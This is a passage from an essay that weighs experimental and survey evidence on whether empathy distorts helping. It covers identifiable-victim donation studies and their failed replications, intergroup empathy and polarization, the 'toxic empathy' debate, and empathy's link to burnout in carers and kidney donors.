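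However, the instruction to imagine may itself have had an effect. McAuliffe and colleagues quote a typical instruction to concentrate on the person's feelings and not worry about attending to all the information. If Batson used similar words in 1995, he in effect gave the students permission to overlook the other children. His defenders can answer that narrowed attention is part of how empathy works. *Paradoxes of person-centred care* (2020), a discussion of ethics in nursing, makes this point about staff who feel strongly for one patient and forget the rest. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the narrowing came from empathy and how much from the instruction.

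McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated the 1986 experiment on social blame in a preregistered study of 280 undergraduates. People who felt more empathy were again more likely to help. But neither instructing participants to imagine the other person's feelings nor telling them that their decision would stay private significantly affected helping. The link between felt empathy and helping is weaker evidence that empathy causes helping than an effect of the instruction would be, because considerate people may both feel more empathy and help more. McCauley and colleagues called their results a partially successful replication.

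Experiments with money also have conflicting results. When 474 people could split ten euros with a stranger either equally or eight to two in their own favour, an exercise that increased their empathy for the stranger did not change their choices. The participants who gave away over 70% in the 2016 experiment had seen recipients who were visibly suffering. A stranger who gets two euros instead of five isn't suffering, and people may feel sympathy for someone without thinking they need the money.

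### From students to organ donors

Most of these experiments tested college students, usually in North America or Western Europe, and recorded one decision about one person in need, made within an hour or so. When a student offers to take eight rounds of shocks for Elaine, we learn something about the student's motives that afternoon, but not whether she would visit Elaine in hospital every week for a year. We also don't know whether a hospital administrator who handled waiting lists every day would treat Sheri as the students did.

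Law and colleagues (2026) compared 176 people from the general population with two groups who had already made large sacrifices: 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their charitable giving. The organ donors stood out for their empathy and the effective altruists for their reasoning. Across the study, empathy and reasoning each predicted fairer and more effective helping, even after the researchers controlled for the other.

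If concern for individuals generally made people unfair, the more empathic participants should have done worse on these measures. Bloom could answer that Law and colleagues measured how empathic people are in general, whereas the students who moved Sheri up the list had just heard her voice. Someone unusually sensitive to suffering might give fairly when nobody in particular is asking and still move Sheri up after listening to her.

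## Donation studies: one victim against many

The students who moved Sheri Summers up the waiting list had heard her speak but knew nothing about the children they moved her past. Bloom thinks the children's number matters as well as their anonymity. He calls empathy "innumerate" because we can't empathise with more than one or two people at a time, so our feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of people who need help. You can imagine being one hungry girl, but if you try to imagine being three million hungry children, you will probably end up imagining one or two of them.

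Bloom thinks compassion avoids this problem. He finds it odd to speak of empathy for the millions of people with malaria, but normal to speak of compassion for them. Persson and Savulescu answer that we also feel more compassion for one identifiable person than for a mass of strangers. They have a point, because being able to speak of compassion for millions doesn't show that we feel more of it for millions than for one. Donation experiments can help test whether we do. They bear on compassion at least as much as on empathy, since researchers have mostly asked donors how sympathetic or upset they felt, not whether they shared the victims' feelings.

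### Rokia and the statistics

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, described four experiments on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one named person than to an anonymous or statistical group. People at a university in Pennsylvania filled in a survey about technology and received five one-dollar bills, along with a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger. Others listed facts, for example that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately.

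In one experiment with 159 people, those who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.38, and those who read the statistics gave $1.14. A third group read about Rokia and also saw the statistics, and gave $1.43. Adding the statistics seems to have lowered the average gift by 95 cents, even though Rokia's need was the same.

In another experiment, Small and colleagues first told some people that donors tend to react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. This cut the average gift to Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36, while gifts to the statistical victims hardly changed, going from $1.17 to $1.26. Doing arithmetic problems beforehand also reduced gifts to Rokia without raising gifts to the others. Thinking made people more consistent only because they gave less to Rokia, which is awkward for Bloom, who wants us to feel less and reason more. Small and colleagues suspect that reasoning could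 increase generosity towards people who arouse little sympathy, such as foreigners. They also point out that there is no correct amount to give, so the results can't show that people gave too much to Rokia or too little to everyone else.

It is less clear that Rokia's letter worked by arousing more feeling. In the experiment with the lesson, people also rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they were, and the ratings were not reliably higher for Rokia than for the statistics. Among people who read about Rokia without the lesson, the ratings correlated at 0.55 with the size of the gift, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups. Perhaps people relied more on their feelings in deciding about Rokia, although they didn't feel much more. But each group had only about thirty people, so the difference between the correlations could be chance.

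### One child or eight

Unlike the statistical victims, Rokia had a name and a face and was only one person. Kogut and Ritov (2005) separated these two differences in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight, who in either case would die unless somebody raised the same 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. Some students learned nothing else about the children, while others learned each child's age, age and name, or age, name and face. The students then said how much they would give.

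| Average offer, in shekels | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 47 | 44 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

Identifying details nearly doubled the amount people offered for a single child but made no difference for a group. On average, people offered no more when the same sum for a drug would save eight lives instead of one. In a later experiment, 78 students who had each just earned ten shekels could donate real money. They gave an average of 6.37 shekels for one identified child and 3.22 for eight.

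The students who could give real money also rated their feelings from 1 to 7. They were more "worried, upset and sad" about one child (5.66) than about eight (4.92), and those who were more upset gave more. Their sympathy and compassion were about the same for one child (5.34) as for eight (5.54), and didn't predict how much they gave. Kogut and Ritov suspect that people overstate their sympathy because they know they are supposed to feel it. They also accept that some of the distress may have been personal distress, in which case some donors gave partly to make themselves feel better. Either way, the compassion that Bloom recommends, like the distress, was not clearly greater for eight children than for one.

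Adding a second victim may be enough to reduce people's response. *Escaping Affect* (Cameron and Payne, 2011) cites a finding that people showed more compassion for one victim than for two. Psychologists call this decline "compassion fade" or "the collapse of compassion", though some also use the terms when compassion merely fails to rise with the number of victims.

### When other researchers tried again

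Later research has found only weak support for the identifiable victim effect. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which would explain a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. The effect was most reliable when donors saw a photograph of a single child in poverty, so the original experiments may have used conditions close to the most favourable for producing it.

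Even 0.05 was probably too high. One of the largest studies in the meta-analysis, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same results, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, and estimated a correlation of 0.002. They also ran a preregistered replication of the Rokia research, which FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists as a failure. In the replication, whether the victim was identifiable explained none of the variation in giving, and the margin of error allowed for at most 0.3%.

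Kogut and Ritov's result also failed to replicate. When other researchers told a similar story to 1,835 Americans online, the offers didn't depend reliably on whether there was one child or eight, or on whether the children had names and faces. People did offer less to children with Russian names. But they could offer at most five imaginary dollars. The average offer was about three, and many people chose the maximum, so the limit could have hidden part of a real difference.

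UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* describes a review in which the effect also failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a type of study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. The field experiments matter because laboratory studies with small sums might miss something that happens when charities send out real appeals. The review also found that researchers who repeat earlier studies publish their failures about as often as their successes, so its conclusion is unlikely to be due to failures being easier to publish.

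Donation experiments now give much less support to Bloom's claim that empathy favours one victim over many than they did when he made it. Most people asked for a few dollars seem to give about the same whether or not they see a child's face.

### Whether people turn the feeling down

Before these replications, Cameron and Payne had defended compassion by offering a different explanation for the collapse. They thought that people can feel for a group but stop themselves because they expect it to be expensive or overwhelming. In a preliminary study, students thought that helping eight children from Darfur, in Sudan, would be more costly than helping one.

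Cameron and Payne then showed 120 students one child or eight, and told half of them that they would later have to say how much they would donate. Students who weren't told this felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Students who were told felt less compassion for eight children than the other students did. This difference is hard to explain if people's feelings simply can't respond to a group.

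In another experiment, sixty students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they were. Those who were good at managing their emotions were more upset about one child than about a group, while those who were bad at it showed no reliable difference. Finally, the researchers asked some students to stay detached and others to let themselves feel whatever came. Those asked to stay detached felt less for eight children than for one, and the others felt about the same for both.

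If people avoid feeling for eight children because it might cost them money, their apparent innumeracy would come from self-interest rather than a limited capacity to feel. This would also support Prinz's suspicion that empathy fails when helping requires sacrifice.

The evidence is thin, though. Among students who expected a request, the drop in compassion from one child to eight was small enough to be due to chance. In the last experiment, the instruction to stay detached did not by itself reliably reduce feeling for eight children, and the conclusion rests on more complicated comparisons between the groups.

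Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the experiment about expecting a request with 1,177 people online. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not the researchers had told them to expect a request. Paul Slovic, a member of the team, had a stake in the dispute because he had worked on the Rokia experiments and has long argued that our feelings register large numbers poorly. But the result doesn't support his side either, since compassion collapsed in neither group.

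Hagman and colleagues also found a flaw in the method. More than half of the people who had not been told about a donation expected to be asked for one anyway, probably because pictures of suffering children usually come with a request for money. They therefore grouped people by what they had expected, and those who expected a request felt slightly more compassion, not less. Cameron and Payne may still be right that some people avoid feeling for large groups, but their best-known experiment no longer gives much support for this.

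Hagman and colleagues' data do support a weaker version of Bloom's charge. Compassion rose a little with the number of children, but that number accounted for only about 2% of the variation in compassion. When the researchers asked people how much of an imaginary $25 they would give, people didn't reliably offer more for eight children than for one.

Part of this effect comes from how the studies measure compassion and giving. Someone who rates her compassion for one child at 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 has only one point left for the other seven children, and someone with $25 can't give eight times $20. There is also no reason to blame empathy in particular. A man who puts ten dollars into every collection box out of duty also ignores how many people the money will help. The experiments show that people making ordinary small donations are insensitive to the number of people in need, but not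 that they would be more sensitive to it if they felt less empathy.

### Three hundred thousand dollars

Empathy could affect whether someone donates, who gets the money, and how much each recipient gets. The harm it does depends heavily on which of these it controls, and a rough calculation shows why.

The drug in Kogut and Ritov's story cost about $300,000. Suppose it would save one patient, whose picture is in the newspaper, and that a health charity elsewhere can prevent one death for every $5,000 it spends. The same $300,000 could then save that patient or prevent sixty deaths. The $5,000 figure is an assumption, but the charity would still prevent thirty deaths at $10,000 each and six at $50,000 each.

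Now suppose that somebody asks 130,000 people for money, and that they respond as generously as the people in the Rokia experiment did:

| Appeal | Average gift | Total | Use of the money | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named patient | $2.38 | $309,400 | The patient's drug | 1 |
| Statistics | $1.14 | $148,200 | Health charity | 29 |
| Named child and statistics | $1.43 | $185,900 | Health charity | 37 |
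| Named child | $2.38 | $309,400 | Health charity | 61 |

Featuring a named child roughly doubles donations, but choosing the health charity over the drug saves about sixty times as many lives. In this example, empathy does good if it only affects how much people give. If it also directs the money to the patient in the newspaper, the loss is far greater than the extra donations could make up for.

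Small and colleagues discuss Baby Jessica, a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and received over $700,000 from the public. That money could have saved more lives elsewhere, but they suggest that people might have given less overall without such victims. They think charities recognise this when they put one child on a poster to raise money for a general cause.

This defence depends on the identifiable victim effect as much as Bloom's objection does. If Maier and colleagues are right, the health charity would raise about as much with statistics as with a named child, and would have no reason to prefer the poster. The replications don't affect the difference between saving one life and saving sixty, however, because that difference depends on where the money goes.

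A charity that used a named child in its appeal would also have to be honest about where the money goes. The letter in the Rokia experiment promised that any money would go to her, but the researchers sent it to Save the Children for its general work. Donors who knew that their money would help other children might give less, perhaps closer to the $1.43 in the table than to the $2.38. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people, avoided this problem by letting donors form a connection with the particular people who receive their gifts, according to a review of Bloom's book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. A donor can first choose the programme for its results and then feel empathy for a recipient.

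It is harder to determine whether empathy gets people to give in the first place. In Kogut and Ritov's experiment with real money, the correlation between distress and the amount given was 0.23. Hagman and colleagues found that people who had thought about donating felt more compassion than people who hadn't. Both findings fit the idea that feeling prompts giving, but kind people may both feel more and give more. Thinking about donating may also cause compassion, by making people dwell on the children's suffering.

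The experiments also reveal little about how donors choose among all the people they could help, because most offered each participant a single cause. But newspapers and television showed Baby Jessica to millions of people at once, so even if each person gave no more than they would have given to a famine appeal, their gifts all went to her. Small and colleagues mention a dog stranded on a ship near Hawaii, for which people contributed more than $48,000. An experiment that finds no difference in donations between one named child and a page of statistics can't show whether people would have sent that money to anyone if they had never heard about the dog.

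## Empathy between groups: brain studies, conflict surveys and politics

The people who sent money for Baby Jessica had nothing against the famine victims who received none. But between hostile groups, empathy for one side's victims may also make people willing to hurt the other side. This is how Bloom argues that empathy encourages violence. It can happen only if people feel more empathy for their own group than for others, and if this difference affects how they treat the others.

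### Pain on a stranger's face

Watching someone in pain usually increases activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, two brain regions that are also active when people feel pain themselves. In 2009 Xu and colleagues scanned Chinese and white students as they watched a needle prick a face or a cotton bud touch it. According to *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy*, both regions responded more strongly to pain in a member of the viewer's own ethnic group.

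Familiarity seems to shrink this gap. Among people who had immigrated within the previous five years, those who had more everyday contact with other races responded more strongly to pain in those races, regardless of how close the contact was. *Brain imaging study suggests that interactions with other cultures can reverse racial, ingroup biases* (Ellwood, 2022) reports that white students who had spent a long time in China responded more strongly to pain on Asian faces than on white ones. These students were not randomly assigned to live in China, and people who already like a culture may be more willing to move there. Still, both findings fit the experiments in which rats freed strangers of the strains they had lived with, and they suggest that humans have no fixed preference for their own race.

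A brain response matters to morality only if it is connected to what people do. In 2010 Hein and colleagues scanned sixteen football fans as they watched supporters of their own team and a rival team receive painful shocks. The left insula responded more to a fellow supporter's pain, and fans with a larger response were more willing to take some of the pain themselves to spare him. When a rival was in pain, a region associated with pleasure became more active, and Scientific American's *Can Empathic Concern Actually Increase Political Polarization?* links this kind of signal to a weaker urge to help. The connection between brain response and helping is the best reason to think that the scans measure something that matters, but sixteen people is a very small sample, and team loyalty could explain both.

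Reviews that combine many scanning experiments make the responses harder to interpret. *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition* (Merritt, MacCormack and colleagues, 2021) combined 50 studies of how people respond to insiders and outsiders. When the task involved empathy and the groups were racial, the right insula responded more reliably to the viewer's own group. But across all the tasks, it responded more reliably to outsiders, perhaps because unfamiliar people attract more attention. If the same region can respond to shared pain in one experiment and to novelty in another, its activity alone doesn't show which the viewer experienced. Merritt and colleagues also point out that their results don't show that any brain response causes biased behaviour.

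In a later review of such scanning experiments, Sng, Lim and colleagues (2026) found 30 studies in which an empathy task produced more activity somewhere in the brain for the viewer's own group, and 14 in which it produced more for outsiders. The typical study had about twenty participants, and some tasks involved imitating gestures or working out what somebody was thinking, which people can do without sharing a feeling. The review pooled only the brain locations where researchers reported a difference, so it can show where differences tend to appear, but not how large they are or how often studies find none.

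When researchers ask people what they feel, the gap in empathy between groups sometimes disappears. In *The negative impact of xenophobia on compassion with suffering out-group members*, Plieger, Marx and colleagues (2022) showed 621 Germans photographs of people in distress, such as a crying child or an injured man. About half saw white people, and the rest saw matching scenes with people who looked North African or Middle Eastern. On a scale from 1 to 7, the photographs touched both groups of participants almost equally (4.59 and 4.56), and the urge to help was, if anything, slightly stronger towards the foreign-looking people. Xenophobic participants felt less for these people, but xenophobia made less difference among participants who were generally empathic. About three-quarters of the participants were women, and on average they leaned to the left, so Germans as a whole might have shown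 a gap.

### When the other group is a rival

An empathy gap between groups doesn't require a difference in race or culture. *Empathy During Crises* mentions experiments in which people felt more for members of their own group even though the researchers had formed the groups at random. Competition widens the gap. In *Their pain gives us pleasure*, Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues (2014) found that members of competing groups felt more empathy for their own side, and that they could be pleased by an opponent's misfortune and annoyed by an opponent's good luck. The researchers traced the gap to dislike of the other side, not to unusually strong feeling for people's own side. If they are right, telling people to feel less for their teammates would not close it.

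Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017), in *Parochial empathy predicts reduced altruism and the endorsement of passive harm*, tested whether "parochial empathy", the difference between a person's empathy for their own group and for a real rival group, predicts how that person treats the rival group. They told American participants that their English-speaking team would compete in a puzzle contest against Arabic speakers. Before the contest, each participant read about good things and bad things, such as falling seriously ill, that had supposedly happened to eight people on each team, and rated how good and how bad each event made them feel.

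Among the 84 participants who passed the attention checks, empathy scores averaged 80.7 for the Americans and 78.3 for the Arabs, a small gap that varied from person to person. After the contest, participants could solve up to twenty more puzzles, each earning ten cents for the Arab Red Crescent. A week later, 68 of them said what share of American visas should go to Arabs and divided a bonus between victims of the Boston Marathon bombing and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen. Participants with a larger gap in favor of the Americans tended to do less for Arabs on every measure. The correlations were at least 0.24, so the gap explained a modest part of the differences between people.

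Bruneau and colleagues also surveyed Hungarians about refugees and Greeks about Germans. In all three samples, people with more empathy for the other group were more willing to help it and less willing to support "passive harm", such as stopping others from relieving its suffering. The opposite was true of people with more empathy for their own group. Both results held after the researchers controlled for people's general concern for others. So a peace programme that makes everyone more empathic could achieve nothing if empathy for their own side increased just as much.

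That is the best survey evidence for Bloom's charge, but the harmful effect of feeling for one's own group may be partly an artifact of the method. Suppose an American man and an American woman both rate their feelings about Arabs at 75. He also gives Americans 75, while she tends to choose high numbers and gives them 95. Her 75 for Arabs probably reflects less feeling than his, so she would help Arabs less. The analysis would then attribute the difference to her strong feeling for Americans, even if that feeling did Arabs no harm. Bruneau and colleagues also measured something closer to concern than to shared feeling, since they asked participants how they felt about an event, not whether they felt what the person in it felt.

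Bruneau and colleagues cite interviews with people who had carried out or attempted extreme violence against another group. These people felt a great deal of empathy for their own community, which counts against the idea that political violence comes from a lack of empathy. But the interviews don't show that empathy produced the violence, because many people feel just as strongly for their community and never attack anyone.

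### Hot sauce for a rival

In *Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others* (2014), Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin tested whether empathy can cause aggression. They gave 162 people a story about a student short of money, who was distressed about it in one version but not in the other. The student was going to compete against a stranger, and the participants decided how much hot sauce the stranger would have to eat. The Independent's *Empathy is linked to violence and aggression, say US psychologists* stressed that the stranger had done nothing wrong.

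Poulin said in University at Buffalo's *Can love make us mean?* (2014) that the aggression didn't come from anger or from feeling personally threatened. That makes it more like the students' treatment of the other children on Sheri Summers's waiting list than like revenge. Someone who wants the poor student to win has a reason to handicap the rival, whatever they feel about him.

Bloom wrote about the experiment under a headline saying that caring for one person can foster "baseless aggression" towards another. Farsides (2015), in *Can empathy foster baseless aggression?*, found no compelling evidence of this, and I think his doubts are justified. Empathy increased the amount of hot sauce when combined with a variant of a gene that affects how people respond to the hormone oxytocin, or with both the student's distress and a variant of a gene for another hormone, vasopressin. Dividing 162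 people by empathy, distress and genes leaves about twenty in each group, and researchers who test several such combinations will often find one that stands out by chance.

### Concern and party hostility

In *How Empathic Concern Fuels Political Polarization*, Simas, Clifford and Kirkland (2020) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They measured empathic concern with a standard questionnaire, which includes statements such as "Sometimes I don't feel very sorry for other people when they are having problems". People with high empathic concern disagree with this statement. Respondents also rated the Democratic and Republican parties.

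People who scored higher on concern disliked the other party more. According to the statistical model, someone with the highest possible score was 27 percentage points more likely to give the other party the worst rating than someone with the lowest. But people who scored higher were also less bothered by contact with opponents. Someone with the highest score was 32 points more likely than someone with the lowest not to mind at all if a relative married a supporter of the other party, or if a neighbour put up its campaign sign. Very few people score at either extreme, so the differences between most people are much smaller.

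Simas and colleagues then gave 1,232 students at the University of Houston an article about a campus protest that forced the cancellation of a speech and in which a protester struck a bystander. The article said the speaker was known for insulting either the student's own party or the opposing one. Students fairly high in empathic concern wanted to stop the speaker more when he insulted their own party (3.77 on a seven-point scale) than when he insulted the other party (3.22). Students low in empathic concern showed no such difference.

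The researchers also asked how amused the students were that the bystander got hurt. Among students fairly high in concern, the chance of being at least slightly amused was 68% if the bystander had wanted to hear the hostile speaker and 54% if he had wanted to hear the friendly one. More concerned students were less amused in both cases, though the difference was smaller when he had wanted to hear the hostile speaker. They also felt more sympathy for the bystander and were less inclined to punish the protesters, whichever party was involved. Overall they were kinder, but they were also more partisan in some of their reactions.

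In *Empathic Concern and Perspective-Taking Have Opposite Effects on Affective Polarization*, Gillissen, Rooduijn and Schumacher (2024) repeated both studies in the Netherlands, where many parties compete and often have to govern together. Among 1,258 Dutch voters, people with more concern for others again liked their favourite party more and their least favourite party less. People who said they often tried to see others' point of view showed less hostility, even though the two traits tend to go together.

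The Dutch experiment had 438 students. Concerned students again wanted to censor a hostile speaker more than a friendly one, but this bias didn't grow with concern as it had in Houston, though the sample was large enough to detect such an effect. Students who scored highest on taking others' point of view showed no bias. The researchers had planned to recruit 900 students, and 438 were too few to properly test the finding about amusement.

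These results fit Bloom's view that cognitive empathy is useful, but they fit less well with his preference for compassion, because the questionnaire measured compassion rather than shared feeling. The results are also correlational, since researchers randomly assigned the articles but not the students' level of concern. Another trait, such as caring strongly about moral questions, may make people both more concerned and angrier at a party they think does harm.

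### Hearing one person's story

Batson came to the opposite conclusion about groups. In experiments published in 1997, he and his colleagues had people listen to an interview with a member of a stigmatised group, such as a young woman with AIDS or a homeless man. Listeners told to imagine the speaker's feelings had more positive attitudes towards people with AIDS or homeless people in general. In 2002 Batson's team reported that students who had imagined a drug addict's feelings allocated more money to helping other addicts, though none of it would go to him. In these experiments, empathy focused on one person, as Bloom says it does, but it made people care more about others in the same position.

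*Empathy increases warmth toward Syrian and Afghans, but not Ukrainians* reports a similar experiment in Türkiye. After taking the perspective of people who were short of basic resources, Turkish citizens felt warmer towards Syrian and Afghan refugees, but not Ukrainian ones. Most Syrians and Afghans are Muslims, as most Turks are, so similarity may explain which refugees benefited.

In *Minding the Gap*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe reduced the gap between empathy for insiders and outsiders by giving participants short descriptions of the people involved. The descriptions that helped drew attention away from the groups and towards what each person was thinking. They made participants less partial but did not increase empathy overall, which suggests that people can become fairer without feeling more empathy.

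The most realistic evidence comes from political canvassing. In a 2015 experiment with 501 voters in Miami, canvassers went door to door and talked with some voters about transgender people for about ten minutes, and with others about recycling. They asked the first group to remember a time when somebody had judged them for being different and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported in 2016 that these conversations made voters warmer towards transgender people by roughly ten points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the change lasted at least three months.

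Later trials found smaller effects. In 2020 Kalla and Broockman published three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven places about transgender people or unauthorised immigrants. In the first, conversations that contained only arguments had no effect. When the canvassers and voters also shared their own experiences, and the canvassers listened without judging, attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. That would move a voter from the middle of the population to a position more favourable than about 53% of people. The change is small, but a campaign that reaches many voters might think it well worth a ten-minute conversation with each.

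The trials don't establish that empathy caused the results. Stories also give voters information, and being heard without criticism may make anyone less defensive. In further experiments, Kalla and Broockman found that hearing about an outsider's experiences reduced prejudice more reliably than trying to imagine the outsider's position. But a story can also arouse concern, so it is hard to separate the effects of what voters learned from the effects of what they felt. The trials do show that personal stories about outsiders don't generally backfire.

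Law and colleagues argue in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* that bias isn't part of empathy itself. They think attention, beliefs and motives narrow empathy, and that people should learn to empathise with distant strangers rather than empathise less. The canvassing results give this some support. But opponents in a real conflict are often people we fear or resent, and a campaigner can't easily persuade someone to listen to an enemy for ten minutes.

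### "Toxic" and "suicidal" empathy

In 2025 and 2026, Americans argued publicly about a different danger of empathy. Allie Beth Stuckey, a conservative Christian podcaster, claims in *Toxic Empathy* (2024) that progressives exploit Christians' compassion to win support for abortion, transgender rights and lenient immigration policies. She thinks empathy becomes toxic when feeling for someone makes you affirm what is false or sinful, or forget somebody else, such as the unborn child in an abortion.

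The pastor Joe Rigney makes a theological version of the complaint in *The Sin of Empathy* (2025). He compares a sufferer to someone sinking in quicksand. A compassionate person reaches out while keeping hold of firm ground, but an empathetic person jumps in and sinks too. Gad Saad, a marketing professor who applies evolutionary psychology to politics, uses the phrase "suicidal empathy". He thinks empathy is a valuable evolved trait that has misfired in Western countries, leading them to favor criminals over victims and illegal immigrants over citizens. Elon Musk repeated Saad's phrase on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, though he also said that people should care about others.

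Christian critics answer that understanding why someone suffers doesn't mean approving of what they do, and point to Paul's instruction to weep with those who weep. They also worry that the word "toxic" lets people dismiss a stranger's suffering without asking whether the stranger has a just claim. In the same month as Musk's interview, Pope Francis wrote to the American bishops about the treatment of migrants. He rejected the idea that Christian love spreads outward in circles from those closest to us, and offered the Good Samaritan as a better model.

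Like Bloom, Rigney prefers compassion to shared feeling, and Stuckey's complaint that we forget the person on the other side of a dispute is close to Bloom's complaint that empathy works like a spotlight, focusing on some people and leaving out others. But Bloom thinks empathy leads us to give outsiders too little, while Saad thinks it leads us to give them too much. If Bloom's account is complete, a more empathic country should be harsher to foreigners, and if Saad's is, it should be more lenient.

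One finding fits Saad's prediction better. PsyPost's *How empathy and race shape American attitudes toward refugees* (2026) describes a survey in which people with more general empathy were much more supportive of refugees, and empathy predicted support better than traditional demographic characteristics did. Bruneau and colleagues' results suggest why findings can differ, since empathy for refugees and empathy for their own people had opposite effects on Hungarians.

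But whether empathy is suicidal depends on more than whether it makes people more welcoming. It also depends on whether admitting refugees harms the host country, through its effects on crime, wages and public budgets, and on how much a government may favour its own citizens. Someone who agrees with Saad on both questions can still think empathy is good to have when deciding how to treat the people a country turns away.

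The complaint has not persuaded most Americans. In 2025 the pollster Public Religion Research Institute asked people to choose between two statements about empathy. Roughly four in five chose the statement that it is a moral value and the foundation of a healthy society, and about one in six chose the other, that it is a dangerous emotion that undermines a society guided by God's truth. Stuckey's position is more moderate, that empathy is good until it overrides other moral considerations. The two statements are so far apart that someone who agreed with her could reasonably have chosen either, so the poll is weak evidence of how many people share her view.

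## Whether empathy's faults can be corrected: carers, training and reasoned empathy

Stuckey's view that empathy is good until it overrides other moral considerations is useful only if people can prevent that. Prinz thinks they can't. He compares trying to overcome empathy's limits to riding a bicycle across an ocean, and hopes for empathy's "extirpation". Bloom also thinks that on balance we would be better off without it. He recommends what he calls rational compassion, which means caring about people without feeling their pain and working out how best to help them. In his Carnegie Council talk, Bloom accepted that reasoning alone doesn't get anybody to do good, but he thinks compassion, guilt, shame and worry about our reputations can motivate us.

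Persson and Savulescu would rather discipline empathy than remove it. They point out that Bloom himself, imagining that he could design a child's genes, said he would be wary of removing empathy and would make sure that reason could shape and override it. His position is therefore closer to theirs than it sounds, but they still disagree about whether people can redirect their empathy and whether compassion would survive without it.

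### Doctors, nurses and burnout

Carers of the sick see suffering every day, so if sharing it does harm, the harm should show in them. Bloom thinks that doctors who feel their patients' pain burn out, and that the patients don't benefit. Bloom's uncle, when he had cancer, liked the doctors who were confident and honest and didn't mirror his anxiety. A former director of hospital social work in Bloom's audience replied that the young doctors she had seen burn out were the ones who felt little connection with their patients. Bloom agreed that connection matters, but he thinks doctors get it from listening and understanding.

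Psychologists usually define burnout by three symptoms: emotional exhaustion, a cold or cynical attitude towards patients (called depersonalisation), and a feeling of achieving little. Maximiano‐Barreto, Raminelli and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Subdomains of Affective and Cognitive Empathy on Burnout Syndrome*, combined 29 studies covering 11,971 nurses. Overall, more empathic nurses tended to be slightly less burnt out, although the researchers had expected the opposite, as some earlier reviews had found.

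| What the questionnaires measured | Studies | Correlation with burnout |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy overall | 20 | −0.15 |
| Concern | 8 | −0.10 (could be chance) |
| Trying to see another's point of view | 7 | −0.21 |
| Personal distress | 6 | 0.30 |

With a correlation of 0.30, about 60 of every 100 nurses in the more easily distressed half would be in the more burnt-out half, compared with about 40 in the calmer half. This result fits Bloom's warning best. But researchers usually measure personal distress by asking people in a questionnaire whether they feel helpless or lose control in emergencies. A nurse can say yes without sharing any patient's feelings, and someone who panics easily may find hospital work exhausting for many reasons.

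Cairns, Isham and Zachariae (2024), in *The association between empathy and burnout in medical students*, combined 21 studies with 27,129 students and also found an overall correlation of −0.15. They conclude that where students' empathy is high, burnout is "highly likely to be low", which overstates their result, since only about 55 of every 100 students in the more empathic half would be in the less burnt-out half. Most of the link came from cognitive empathy, which went with a stronger sense of accomplishment. Emotional empathy had almost no correlation with exhaustion (−0.02), and it seemed to make no difference whether the questionnaire asked about feeling for other people or feeling with them. That counts against Bloom, because if sharing patients' feelings were exhausting, students who shared them more should be more exhausted.

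Nearly all of these studies measured empathy and burnout only once, so they can't show which came first. Understanding patients may protect nurses from burnout, but exhausted nurses may also lose the patience to understand them. *The association between burnout and empathy in intern medical doctors* uses burnout to predict empathy among 95 junior doctors in Pretoria. The ten who were still engaged with their work had a median empathy score of 120.5, compared with 103 in each of the other groups. These figures would also fit the theory that empathic interns stay engaged. The nurses who felt most may also have resigned before the studies began. And since coldness towards patients is itself a symptom of burnout, an unempathic nurse will by definition look slightly burnt out.

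Working conditions may explain why some surveys find the opposite. *Empathy, Burnout, and Attitudes towards Mental Illness among Spanish Mental Health Nurses* reports more burnout among the more empathic nurses. *Empathy as a Conditional Resource*, published in 2026, reports both patterns in the same group of nurses. Empathy was directly associated with less burnout, but also with more moral distress about the organisation, which was in turn associated with more burnout. Moral distress is what a nurse feels when she knows what a patient needs and can't provide it. On an understaffed ward, the most empathic nurses may feel it most. If this distress causes their burnout, hiring another nurse would help them more than learning to feel less, though this survey can't establish cause either.

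This research is fairly favourable to concern, the attitude Bloom prefers. *To be or not to be empathic* (Lamothe, Boujut and colleagues, 2014), a study of 294 French family doctors, found more burnout in those with less concern for others and in those less inclined to take another's point of view. However, only 39% of the doctors approached took part, and the most burnt out may not have replied.

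### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Fewer than 350 Americans a year give a kidney to a stranger. Law and colleagues found that organ donors were unusually empathetic, and brain scans suggest something similar. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (2019) compares donors with other people as they faced pain themselves and watched a stranger face it. The donors' brain responses to their own distress and to the stranger's were more alike than other people's were.

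These donors pose a problem for both critics. Prinz thinks empathy fails when helping requires sacrifice, but these people made an unusually large sacrifice and seem to share strangers' distress more than most. Bloom thinks empathy needs a particular person to focus on, yet many of these donors do not know who will receive the kidney. However, the researchers scanned them only after they had donated, so donating may have changed how they respond to pain. We also do not know how many equally empathic people have never considered giving away a kidney.

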